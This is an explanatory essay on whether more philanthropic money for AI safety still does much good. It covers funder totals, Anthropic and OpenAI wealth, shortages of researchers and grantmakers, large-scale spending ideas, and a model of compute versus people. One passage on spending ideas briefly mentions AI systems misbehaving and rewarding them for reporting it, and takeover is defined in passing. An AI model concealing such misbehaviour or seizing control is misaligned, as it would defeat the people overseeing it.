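# Where additional AI safety money is argued to retain high returns

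## What a high return at the margin means, and how much money there is

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, either because people misuse it or because it escapes human control. AI safety spending is money spent mainly for that purpose. It pays researchers who study how to make models behave as intended, testers who look for dangerous abilities, lawyers and economists who draft rules, engineers who protect models from theft, and teachers who bring new people into the field. AI companies and governments fund some of this work, and philanthropy funds much of the rest. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

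Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown fast and may soon grow much faster, because people who own large parts of the leading AI companies have promised to give away much of their wealth. People in the field disagree about what more money would do. Many think a new dollar now achieves a good deal less than earlier dollars did, because good researchers, founders and grantmakers (the people who find, judge and oversee grants for a funder) are scarce. Others mostly accept this for ordinary grants to research groups, but think some kinds of spending could grow many times over and still be worth it.

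### Average and marginal return

The average return on spending is the total good it has done divided by the total dollars spent. The marginal return is the good that the next dollar would do. Suppose a foundation has paid for ten projects at $1 million each, best first, and that the best did 100 units of good, the second 90, and so on down to 10. The total is 550 units, and the average is 55 per million. If the eleventh project would do 5 units, a donor who gives another million expecting the average return will get one-eleventh of it.

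Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar does less good than the one before it. In AI safety it has two causes. Funders support the most able people and the best organisations first, so later money goes to weaker ones. Researchers also take up the most important problems first, so even if everyone were equally able, the hundred who bring a field from 900 to 1,000 would work on less important problems than the first hundred did.

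A related idea is absorptive capacity, which is how much money a field or an organisation can spend in a year before the quality of what it buys falls sharply. This capacity can grow. An institute that would waste $50 million this year may use the same sum well in three years, after it has hired managers and found a building. The limit at any moment depends on the bottleneck, the input whose shortage holds back output, so that more of the other inputs adds little. For example, a laboratory with plenty of computers and nobody to run experiments on them gains almost nothing from more computers.

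A kind of spending keeps a high return at the margin if its next dollar would still do a lot of good after its budget had grown several times over. Its first dollar need not do the most good. A programme that starts out doing half as much good per dollar as the best research grant, but whose returns hardly fall, will overtake research grants once their returns have fallen far enough. Nobody can observe the good a grant does in preventing a catastrophe, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves no record of which grant prevented it. Every number for the marginal return of AI safety money is therefore somebody's judgement.

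### What philanthropists give now

One commentator estimated in July that philanthropists will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, with roughly $1.2 billion coming from Coefficient Giving and $400 million from everyone else. The commentator also estimated that giving has recently grown about 1.6-fold a year. At that pace, it would double every eighteen months and pass $4 billion in 2028.

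A funder-by-funder count gives a similar total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors publicly fund projects, lists what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
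| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, strongest in Europe and Asia | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process funded by Jaan Tallinn, now with Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | New pooled grant process | $0 | $45M |
| Six smaller funders | | about $32M | about $93M |

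The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion and the 2025 column to about $570 million. The implied threefold increase is much steeper than 1.6-fold, but it is unreliable, partly because the 2026 figures are largely plans. One of them, Longview's $200 million, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only AI, while its 2025 figure comes from a public grants list that omits some grants. Some money is also counted twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. A 2026 total between $1.5 billion and $2 billion seems safe, but the growth rate is much less certain.

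These totals exclude government spending on testing institutes, AI companies' spending on their own safety researchers, and donations to political campaigns, which are not nonprofits. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund mentions this promise but leaves it out of the table.

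### What the AI fortunes could add

An estimate by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, set off much of the current planning. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) adds up three pools of wealth at May 2026 valuations. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI, which was valued at $850 billion, so its stake was worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that pledge was worth about $90 billion if they together held 13% of a $900 billion company. Anthropic's employees, whose gifts of stock the company matches, accounted for about another $60 billion. The total is about $370 billion, which would provide $37 billion a year if the owners gave away 10% annually.

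Valuations have risen since. Anthropic went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, and at the offering price the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That implies the founders' stake is closer to 9% than 13%. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, values that fund at about $80 billion, employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching gifts at $53 billion. OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, and 26% of that is $325 billion. With these numbers, Ransohoff's sum comes to nearly $600 billion, or almost $60 billion a year at the same payout rate.

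Only part of this will ever reach AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models the path as a funnel in which the owners must first be able to sell, then give, and then choose AI safety over other causes.

Shareholders have to sell before they can give the proceeds away, and at Anthropic the selling has barely begun. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, in many cases 60 days ahead. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the prospectus's staggered schedule for releasing shares from the lock-up. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes no later than 180 days after the prospectus, or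 about the middle of May 2027, and more follow through that summer. OpenAI is still private, and Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* puts its listing in 2027, but the OpenAI Foundation has already started giving.

Nobody knows how fast the owners will give, and estimates differ by a factor of ten. In a public conversation that Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away only 1% or 1.5% a year. He expects wealth advisers to steer Anthropic's staff towards donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average and that 10% was "not a crazy assumption".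 Reich did not dispute the average but noted that it can include accounts that sit untouched for decades. He also acknowledged that donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to hurry that Rockefeller and Carnegie lacked.

Existing funders' plans give some idea of which causes the money will go to. About half of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026 goes to global health, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The OpenAI Foundation plans to commit about $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, with curing diseases among its priorities, and Manifund expects only about a quarter of that sum to count as AI safety. The first commitment from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Employees may favour safety more. TechCrunch's interviews,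 as reported by UA.News, suggest that much of their money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good.

Even a small share would matter, though. A tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year is $3.7 billion, more than twice what philanthropists now give to AI safety. A tenth of a 1.5% payout from the same assets is about $560 million, a useful but modest addition. Zach Stein-Perlman, who evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, has guessed that almost $100 billion would eventually be available for AI safety philanthropy, and noted that another informed person put the figure at $40 billion. All of these sums depend on the share prices of two companies. TNW argues that a crash in AI stocks would therefore cut the budget for outside scrutiny of AI companies just as the case for scrutiny was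 growing stronger.

American charities already take in about $600 billion a year, and Ransohoff thinks they could handle another $50 billion without much trouble. She worries that there may not be $50 billion worth of projects that these particular donors would want to fund. That sum would cover 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank with a budget of about $10 million. The worry applies more strongly to AI safety, which is a far smaller field than American charity as a whole.

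### How fast returns might fall

Stein-Perlman guesses that doubling the yearly rate of AI safety giving would roughly halve the value of the next dollar. He also thinks opportunities at the current margin are already several times worse than the average one donors fund.

The simplest curve that fits the first guess makes the value of the next dollar inversely proportional to total spending. If S is yearly spending and k is a constant, the next dollar is worth k/S: double S and the value halves, multiply S by ten and it falls to a tenth. Adding up the value of every dollar between one level of spending, S₁, and a higher one, S₂, gives a total gain of k × ln(S₂/S₁), where ln is the natural logarithm. Total benefit therefore grows with the logarithm of spending. Each doubling adds the same amount of good, and each costs twice as much as the one before. (The formula breaks down at zero, so the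 curve has to start from some small positive budget. If it starts at $10 million a year and runs to $1.6 billion, the average dollar does about five times as much good as the last one, which agrees well enough with "several times".)

Calculating returns from the curve requires a value for the next dollar today. The July estimate that gave the $1.6 billion figure also included a value of about 15 basis points per billion dollars for good opportunities at the current margin. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so another billion would lower the chance of an AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humans) by about 0.15 percentage points, or do as much good in some other way. With S = $1.6 billion, k is 24 basis points. Doubling the budget to $3.2 billion then adds 24 × 0.69, or about 17 basis points, and a tenfold increase to $16 billion adds 24 × 2.3, or about 55.

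If returns had stayed flat, the tenfold increase would have bought a reduction of 216 basis points. On this curve it buys 55, about a quarter as much, and after the increase another billion dollars buys only 1.5 more. But 55 basis points is more than half a percentage point off the chance of a global catastrophe, which many people would think cheap at $14.4 billion a year.

These inputs are one commentator's guesses, published without a derivation, and the logarithmic curve joining them is only an illustration. A useful check is to change the slope and keep the starting value the same.

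| If doubling the budget makes the next dollar's value... | Gain from doubling | Gain from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| stay the same | 24 basis points | 216 basis points |
| fall by about 30% | 20 | 104 |
| fall by half | 17 | 55 |
| fall by three quarters | 12 | 22 |

The flattest and steepest curves differ by a factor of two if the budget doubles, and by a factor of ten if it grows tenfold. So people who disagree about diminishing returns can agree that the field should spend somewhat more next year and still disagree widely about what to do with $16 billion.

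A single curve of returns for the whole field also averages over very different kinds of spending. Those who want budgets to grow many times over argue that returns decline more slowly for four kinds of spending than for grants to research groups. The first is compute, the computing power needed to train, run and study AI models, perhaps including AI systems that do safety research themselves. The second is large experiments, which cost more than a typical research grant can cover. The third is technical and policy capacity in and around government. The fourth is security, which ranges from guarding a trained model's weights (the numbers anyone would need to copy in order to run it) to building hardware that can verify or limit how people use AI chips.

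## The case that extra money now buys little

Those who doubt the value of extra money think that AI safety is short of people and that money can't quickly supply more. The Counterfactual, a newsletter on AI safety funding, argued in May 2026 that "the absorptive capacity for research funding doesn't exist." The claim is limited to research, since the newsletter favors spending billions on media campaigns and politics. Leicht, in *The flood*, thinks only a few advocacy groups in Washington are in a position to use such money. Some funders partly agree that people are the constraint. Coefficient Giving (2026), advertising more than ten posts that spring, wrote, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." Austin Chen of Manifund, talking about the coming wealth, said that when money is plentiful, the field runs short of "orgs, projects, people, and good ideas".

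The Counterfactual puts the field at a few thousand people. If there are 3,000, and each costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole field costs $900 million a year. AI companies and governments already pay many of those people. Spending another $1 billion a year the same way would require about 3,300 more people. If the field can't find them, the money has to go to higher pay or to something other than people's time.

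### The best people and problems go first

The leading research groups no longer struggle to raise money. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) reports that in 2025 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised more than $30 million and MATS, a fellowship for new researchers, nearly $40 million. If funders have chosen well, the next dollar goes to a group they ranked lower. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the funder expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to stay focused on its most important bets. Those rejected proposals are roughly what extra money would fund if nothing else changed.

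The same argument is weaker for research problems. It assumes that someone has ranked the problems and worked down from the top, and grantmakers' own accounts suggest otherwise. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) writes that Coefficient wants dozens of projects that nobody has started, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more outside auditors, and technology for verifying international agreements. In a comment on Jake Mendel's recruitment post, *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), a colleague wrote that without Mendel the funder would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because nobody else on the team knew those areas as well. The colleague guessed that other areas of similar size are still neglected.

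If that is right, which problems get money first depends a good deal on whom the funder has been able to hire. Some important problems may still be unfunded, though a problem can also lack funding because it isn't worth funding.

### Senior people take years to train

The sceptics' argument about time is stronger. A donor can double a research budget in a day, but learning to pick good problems and supervise other people usually takes years. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, and a grant doesn't raise that number. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and they trust recommendations from people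 who have worked with a candidate more than credentials or publications. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

Fellowships give newcomers a few months of research under a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical fellowships this year. If one senior researcher can supervise five juniors, employing 2,000 of these graduates would require 400 senior researchers with time to supervise, in a field of a few thousand people.

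AI tools may be making the mismatch worse. People in the MATS interviews said senior engineers get far more out of coding agents because they notice badly designed code. Juniors tend to accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

Managers are scarce too. A good head of operations can let an organisation hire several more researchers, but according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers mostly find junior people who care about the mission or experienced people who don't. The review also attributes the shortage to the field's incentives, because founding or running an organisation is riskier than being a researcher and brings little extra pay or status.

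Not all of this takes years to fix, because many experienced managers work in other fields and some want to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years in technology, policy, law and similar work, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. A reader of *Talent Constraints* objected that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people with movement-building experience, and suggested that AI safety was looking in the wrong places. Money can help bring in experienced people like these by paying for recruiters, training and a salary during the move, but it can do much less about the shortage of people with good research judgement.

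People assert a shortage of founders more often than they document it. *Talent Constraints* found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, and its author knew of no incubator that had reported a lack of promising ones. Muehlhauser does think founders are scarce, but adds that grantmakers can find more by spending time searching, and that much of Coefficient's success has come from people outside its networks. On this view, much of the founder shortage comes from having too few grantmakers to do the searching.

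### Few people can judge a grant

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient, roughly estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world work on AI safety grants, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats his estimate. Dividing this year's $1.6 billion among them gives $27 million to $53 million per person.

A more widely quoted figure, from Mendel's November 2025 post, is that three people at Coefficient Giving moved $140 million in a year. The technical AI safety team had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to pass $140 million in 2025 with three grant investigators, or about $47 million each. Coefficient's official totals are larger because they also include security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field). It committed $168 million to this wider portfolio in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, not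 counting biosecurity grants. It still names staff time as its main constraint.

When grantmakers are the bottleneck, the next dollar may do nothing for a while. Muehlhauser writes that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have moved usually "sit in an account for another year". The jobs seem hard to fill. Coefficient extended its spring deadline by a week because too few people had applied, and its hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned. When Mendel got an offer in 2024, no other candidate remained. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* notes that there is no well-developed pipeline for training grantmakers. The problem also predates the current surge in funding. *New roles on my team*, an earlier recruitment post, described Coefficient's technical safety giving as far below the level where it should settle.

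The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser that this didn't match what he saw. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He also cited the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes on temporary grantmakers, sometimes Alexander himself, to investigate for a month or two and then give out millions. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

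Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors so as not to depend on Coefficient. It may only recently have become able to spend more, or be waiting for someone to review it. Or it may be able to do some good with the money, but less than Coefficient's threshold requires. The last reason is a case of diminishing returns, but waiting for review isn't, because the organisation might use its next dollar very well and nobody has had time to check. Muehlhauser didn't say how many groups fall into each category, which is what an outside donor would most like to know.

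Muehlhauser also said temporary staff wouldn't solve the problem, because new hires on his team would spend most of their time deciding what a field lacks and then finding someone to start it. That work takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

Funders can also spend less time on each grant, as Coefficient Giving has begun to do. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the funder approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Staff also use AI to gather information and draft rough cost-effectiveness estimates, according to Coefficient Giving's *How we use AI to speed up our work*. These changes let each person grant more money. A sceptic would answer that hurried judgement leads a field to fund weaker projects,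 and nobody has yet compared the quick grants with the slow ones.

In the conversation with Chen, Oliver Habryka of the web forum LessWrong doubted that grantmaking should be a full-time profession, since people who do nothing else lose contact with the work they judge. He thinks trust is an earlier obstacle. A newly rich donor has to find someone they would trust with most of their fortune, and few people qualify. Hiring more grantmakers at existing foundations won't help much if the new donors don't trust those foundations.

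### What happened when one team tripled

The best-known evidence against the sceptics is also in Mendel's post. Over about a year, the technical team tripled its headcount and roughly tripled its grants, and its members thought that the spread of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. (The Counterfactual credits this passage to Hazell, but it is Mendel's.)

In 2024 the team was limited by the number of staff available to give money away, and good projects existed, or could be created, beyond those it funded. With more investigators, by its own account, it made about three times as many of the best grants as well as of the marginal ones. If it had already funded everything good in 2024, the extra investigators would have found only weaker proposals.

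Mendel's explanation is that grantmakers spend much of their time prompting people to propose projects they otherwise wouldn't. Jason Gross once asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something much larger. They went on to found Theorem, a startup that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. The founders say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. Theorem has since raised money from investors at a high valuation, which is good evidence that the founders were able but rather weak evidence that the grant made AI safer.

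The tripling has similar limits as evidence. The grantmakers judged the impact of their own grants, in an advertisement for their own jobs, before much of the research could have produced results. Growth from $40 million to $140 million at one funder is also weak evidence of what would happen at $10 billion, when every funder would be competing for the same founders. And a busy team judging by impression might have missed a modest decline. If the whole field grew 1.6-fold that year and the next dollar's value fell in proportion, the drop would be just under 40%.

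Still, the result shifts a donor's question from how much to give to which funder to give through. Another $50 million may sit unspent at a funder with no spare staff, but might do nearly as much good as earlier money if it came with a capable new grantmaker. The number of grantmakers has so far grown quickly from a small base. Longview Philanthropy, for example, went from four to ten in a year. *Talent Constraints* guesses that foundations can't grow much faster than this without losing quality. Even so, a field that began with 50 grantmakers and doubled their number each year would have 400 after three years, though many of them could otherwise have done research.

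### What the field has absorbed so far

Paying for more fellowship places would not help programmes that don't fill the ones they have. Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, yet many of these same programmes admit fewer people than they have room for. So do at least a few of the 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance.

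Programmes could still be wrong to leave places empty. According to the review, even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and reviewers facing thousands of applications have very little time for each. One frustrated reader of Muehlhauser's post did not believe in the shortage and reckoned that every vacancy must attract at least ten qualified people. Nobody has published a test of what happens when a programme lowers its selection standards.

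Grants to organisations suggest the opposite. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. Coefficient has also recently granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch's grant is more than twice what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, so its yearly support has risen at least 2.7-fold. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is the $160 million it has approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

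Research can absorb hundreds of millions of dollars, so the newsletter goes too far in saying it has no capacity. Whether it can absorb billions is much less clear. A multi-year grant counts in full in the year a funder commits it. The Kairos, Redwood and Epoch grants, for example, total $188 million but pay for only about $83 million of work a year. Hiring also doesn't show that the new staff's work is as good as that of earlier staff.

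Rising pay could also make the field appear to have put more money to good use than it has, because grant totals don't show whether higher salaries attract new people or go to those already in the field. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent. The Counterfactual proposes paying $500,000 to $1 million a year to attract senior researchers from AI companies. At $1 million each, $1 billion pays for 1,000 people a year, compared with 3,300 in the arithmetic above. Such pay may be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise stay at an AI company and make models more powerful. But if most of the increase goes to people who already work in AI safety, the field spends more for the same work.

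### What would change a sceptic's mind

Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from people who are recruiting or raising money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily, by its own account, on a few sources, especially Coefficient's grantmakers and MATS. A sceptic could reasonably wait for more independent evidence before accepting either side's case.

Coefficient could test Mendel's claim by waiting two or three years, then giving outside reviewers a sample of grants from before and after its expansion without saying which were which. If the later grants did as well, the claim would rest on more than the team's own opinion. Fellowships could admit some applicants from just below the usual cut-off and follow their careers. If those people did as well as the rest, much of the apparent talent shortage would be due to reluctance to take a chance on people.

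Incubators could publish how many credible founders they turn away, and whether the reason was money or quality. The field also lacks a reliable count of its workforce, so nobody can tell whether spending is growing faster than the number of people it pays for. If employers began to fill senior posts faster without raising pay, that would suggest that this year's fellows were becoming supervisors sooner than the sceptics expect.

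The largest test of this view is already under way at Redwood and Kairos, which each have funding for two years, and Epoch, which has funding for three. Sceptics should revise their view if, by the end of those grants, outside experts judge that the three organisations' output of good work has grown roughly in proportion to their budgets. If the organisations have doubled their staff but published about as much of value as before, the sceptics will have been right about research, at least when funders try to expand it this quickly.

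## The case that some kinds of spending can grow a great deal

Proponents of this case accept most of what sceptics say about the shortage of people. They argue that returns fall fast where a donor has to turn money into scarce researchers, founders or grantmakers, but much more slowly where the donor can buy something that a large industry already makes. A $100 million research programme needs hundreds of people whom the field doesn't have, while a $100 million order for computing power needs a contract and a few engineers. Spending on security engineers, chip designers and advertising agencies falls somewhere in between. It also depends on skilled people, but other industries have already trained them, and they far outnumber alignment researchers.

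### What very large sums could buy

In November 2025, a pseudonymous author posted a list of ways to spend huge amounts of money on AI safety and guessed how much several of them could absorb.

| Idea | Guessed ceiling | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries high enough to draw staff from AI companies | $7 billion a year | 50 people at $100 million and 200 at $10 million |
| Protective equipment, in case AI helps someone make a bioweapon | about $3 billion | Three $3 masks for each of 350 million Americans |
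| Public awareness | $500 million a year | A judgement somewhere between an $80 million anti-smoking campaign and Coca-Cola's $4 billion of advertising |
| Compute for safety researchers | $100 million a year | A rough guess |
| US "gold card" residence permits for foreign researchers | $100 million | 100 people at $1 million each |

Other ideas on the list have no figure. Donors could pay AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures, such as better physical security at data centres. They could reward AI systems for reporting their own or other systems' misbehaviour. Once AI agents are good enough, donors could also pay for them to do safety research. The author thought the last two could absorb almost unlimited money.

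The author also warned readers against treating the list as advice, because much better donations were available at the time and some of the ideas might be bad. The author meant it as a lower bound on what money could do even if nobody founded another organisation. If budgets rise slowly, the author expects today's safety groups to grow into major research institutions and do better than anything on the list.

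A floor matters more as the field grows. The list doesn't estimate how much any item would lower the risk of catastrophe per dollar, but suppose the items would lower it by 3 basis points per billion dollars, a fifth of the 15 that the July estimate gave for good opportunities today. If each doubling of the budget halves the value of the next dollar, ordinary grants will also be down to 3 basis points per billion once the field spends $8 billion a year. Beyond that, donors would do better to fund the listed items until they reached the list's ceilings.

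The ceilings support the reply less well than they seem to. The yearly items total $7.6 billion, but $7 billion of that is salaries, the spending that most clearly depends on hiring people who are scarce. The other yearly items total $600 million, well under half of what philanthropists are giving in 2026. The masks and residence permits would add a little over $3 billion, but donors wouldn't buy them every year.

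The author also had doubts about the salaries, and offered the $7 billion as the most optimistic case. Many employees are loyal to their companies, and the best are already rich. Meta tried to hire rivals' staff at enormous cost and, in the author's view, got few of the top people. People who did move to safety research might find it less interesting than their old work, or be less good at it. Pay would also have to rise with the value of the AI companies, so the same 250 people would cost more each year.

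The compute figure is probably the least certain, since researchers inside and outside the AI companies disagree about how much compute they could use. NVIDIA's promise to British researchers, worth $50 million a year, would already cover half of that figure.

Public awareness looks like the best example of buying from an existing industry. The Counterfactual makes this argument for its media campaigns, noting that a studio can spend $200 million to $300 million making and marketing a film like *Barbie*, and that advertisers already know how to reach hundreds of millions of people. But the newsletter also reports that *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and very good reviews, took $713,480 at American cinemas, or roughly 64,000 tickets. It attributes this to distribution, since *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix.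 That may be right, but a donor can still pay for a film and not get an audience. The list's author also thought spending on Coca-Cola's scale would backfire.

A ceiling on spending is useful only alongside some estimate of what the money would achieve, because large sums are easy to spend. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* suggests, half in jest, spending a few hundred million dollars "in 5 seconds" by buying Hampshire College and giving $100 million to Manifund's own grant programme.

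### Spending a hundred times more

In a 2025 talk, Austin Chen argued for much larger AI safety budgets by comparing them with other spending. Chen put spending on frontier AI at $100 billion to $500 billion a year and spending on AI safety at $100 million to $500 million, a ratio of about a thousand to one. Spending on AI was growing two- to fivefold a year, so safety budgets would grow just as fast if the ratio stayed the same. Chen expected safety's share to rise as more people became worried. Climate change nonprofits spend around $10 billion a year, roughly 100 times Chen's lower figure for AI safety. Chen thought people would worry more about losing their jobs and their power within a few years than about a couple of degrees of warming over a century.

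The gap is a hundredfold only with that lower figure. It is twentyfold against $500 million and about sixfold against this year's $1.6 billion. The comparison also shows only that the public will pay for a cause on this scale, not that the last billion spent on climate does much good.

Chen argued that a grant normally covers a project's cost regardless of its value, so a group that does something extremely valuable has no surplus to expand with. Grants are also slow and restrictive, and funders sometimes hold back in the hope that another funder will pay. Chen compared the system to a command economy and doubted that it could handle billions.

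Manifund's partial answer is regranting, in which people with other jobs receive a budget to give away at their discretion. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and a more ambitious programme would give its 15 proven regrantors starting budgets of $200,000 each. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. Its best example is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that has since merged into Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the grant had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's total budget to date of $5.2 million.

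That calculation measures how much money Timaeus and Resolution later raised, and Manifund chose the example while fundraising for itself. Regranting is also tiny so far. Giving away $1 billion in budgets of $200,000 would take 5,000 regrantors, probably more people than now work in AI safety. Manifund plans to give bigger budgets to regrantors who choose well, which would reduce the number needed, but the method still depends on finding people with good judgement.

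### People and compute in a simple model

Both sides agree that some inputs are easy to buy and others aren't, but they disagree about what happens when a donor adds a lot of the first kind and none of the second. Economists describe this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2 will raise its compute per researcher by about 20%, because compute can do much of the researchers' work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the increase will be only about 5%. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are called substitutes. Those with an elasticity below 1 are called complements, and they are worth most when they grow together.

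Let C be a laboratory's compute and P its people, each measured as a multiple of today's level. Write σ for the elasticity and let r = (σ − 1)/σ. If compute has a weight of 30%, then

output = (0.3 × Cʳ + 0.7 × Pʳ)^(1/r)

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes C^0.3 × P^0.7. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its influence on output. A 30% weight on compute therefore describes a laboratory that now spends 30% of its budget on compute.

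Now keep the number of people fixed and add compute.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times | Ceiling | Value of the next unit of compute after the tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.37 times | 1.42 times | 1.43 times | 2% of what it was |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | none | 20% |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 13.7 times | none | 52% |

The number of people limits output in the first row. With σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(0.3/C + 0.7/P). As compute grows while the number of people stays the same, 0.3/C shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.7, or 1.43. By then the laboratory has enough compute to run any experiment, but nobody free to design new ones or interpret the results. A donor who gives it 100 times the compute therefore adds almost no more output than one who gives it 10 times.

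Returns diminish in the other two rows as well. A laboratory that spends $3 million on compute and $7 million on people would need $37 million after the tenfold increase in compute. That is 3.7 times its old budget, and output grows by less than that in every row. If the laboratory's returns followed Stein-Perlman's guess for the whole field, its next dollar would be worth 27% of its original value. Extra compute alone beats that figure only if the elasticity is above about 1.2. The optimists' case therefore requires compute to be a real substitute for people, which is a stronger condition than being useful.

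The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. If that weight were 60%, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 1.43 to 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model, so the weight at AI companies is probably at least that high.

### What anyone knows about the elasticity

No published estimate covers safety research. The nearest evidence is about research at AI companies, which economists study to learn whether a shortage of compute would stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' mix of compute and people changed as compute became cheaper relative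 to wages.

When they counted raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which in the model above would turn ten times the compute into 2.9 times the output. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, so ten times the compute would add nothing. Raw compute has become much cheaper, and companies have bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it replaced people. But the largest models have grown so fast that each near-full-size experiment now costs more relative to wages than before, and companies have paid for these experiments anyway.

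Whitfill and Wu leave open which version is right. They had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company always spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

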